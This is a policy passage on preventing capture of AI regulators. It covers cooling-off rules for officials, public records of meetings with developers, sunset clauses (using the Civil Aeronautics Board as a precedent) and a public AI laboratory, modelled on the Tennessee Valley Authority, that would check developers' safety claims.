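Cooling-off periods restrict the work officials can do after leaving government. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, and permanently bars all officials from representing anyone on a specific matter they personally handled. Former officials may still privately advise a company on how to persuade the agency. Job prospects can influence officials' decisions, since the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A waiting period before AI officials could work for a developer they had regulated would be stricter than current law, but would discourage the people whom CAISI already struggles to attract. Congress could offset this by paying them a salary during the waiting period. Wei and colleagues recommend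 better ethics rules and more technical expertise in government.

On the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* page, Birhane and her co-authors draw on the campaigns against tobacco companies to call for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. Health officials can keep tobacco companies at a distance because they need little from them, but officials overseeing AI need developers' data and access to their models. A public record of every meeting would therefore suit them better than a ban on most meetings.

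A sunset clause makes a law or agency expire unless the legislature renews it. The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) is the best example of one working. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most of the CAB's power over routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and the agency closed on 31 December 1984. The number of airlines with scheduled interstate flights rose from 30 to 37 in six years, and average fares per mile fell by 6 per cent after inflation, though GAO could not separate the effect of deregulation from those of recessions and fuel prices. By contrast, Congress has kept renewing a limit on what nuclear companies would pay after an accident. It set the limit in 1957 for ten years, to help a young industry, and most recently renewed it in 2024 for another forty. For AI, a sunset clause would suit legal protections for developers, such as immunity from lawsuits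 or from stricter state rules. It would suit safety duties less well, because developers could end them by blocking renewal.

The government can reduce its dependence on companies' information by running a service itself and comparing companies with it. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power producer, and President Franklin Roosevelt wanted its prices to show whether private companies were charging too much. Private companies nearby cut their prices but complained that the comparison was unfair, since the authority borrowed at lower rates and could assign part of the cost of its dams to flood control.

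A public AI laboratory would be more useful as a check on developers' safety claims than on their prices. Its staff could repeat a developer's tests, estimate how long a review needs to take, and tell officials whether a threshold still separates dangerous models from harmless ones. It would need enough computing power to run and modify the largest models, which costs much less than training one from scratch. Many of its staff would have worked for developers or would hope to, so it would need the cooling-off rules too.
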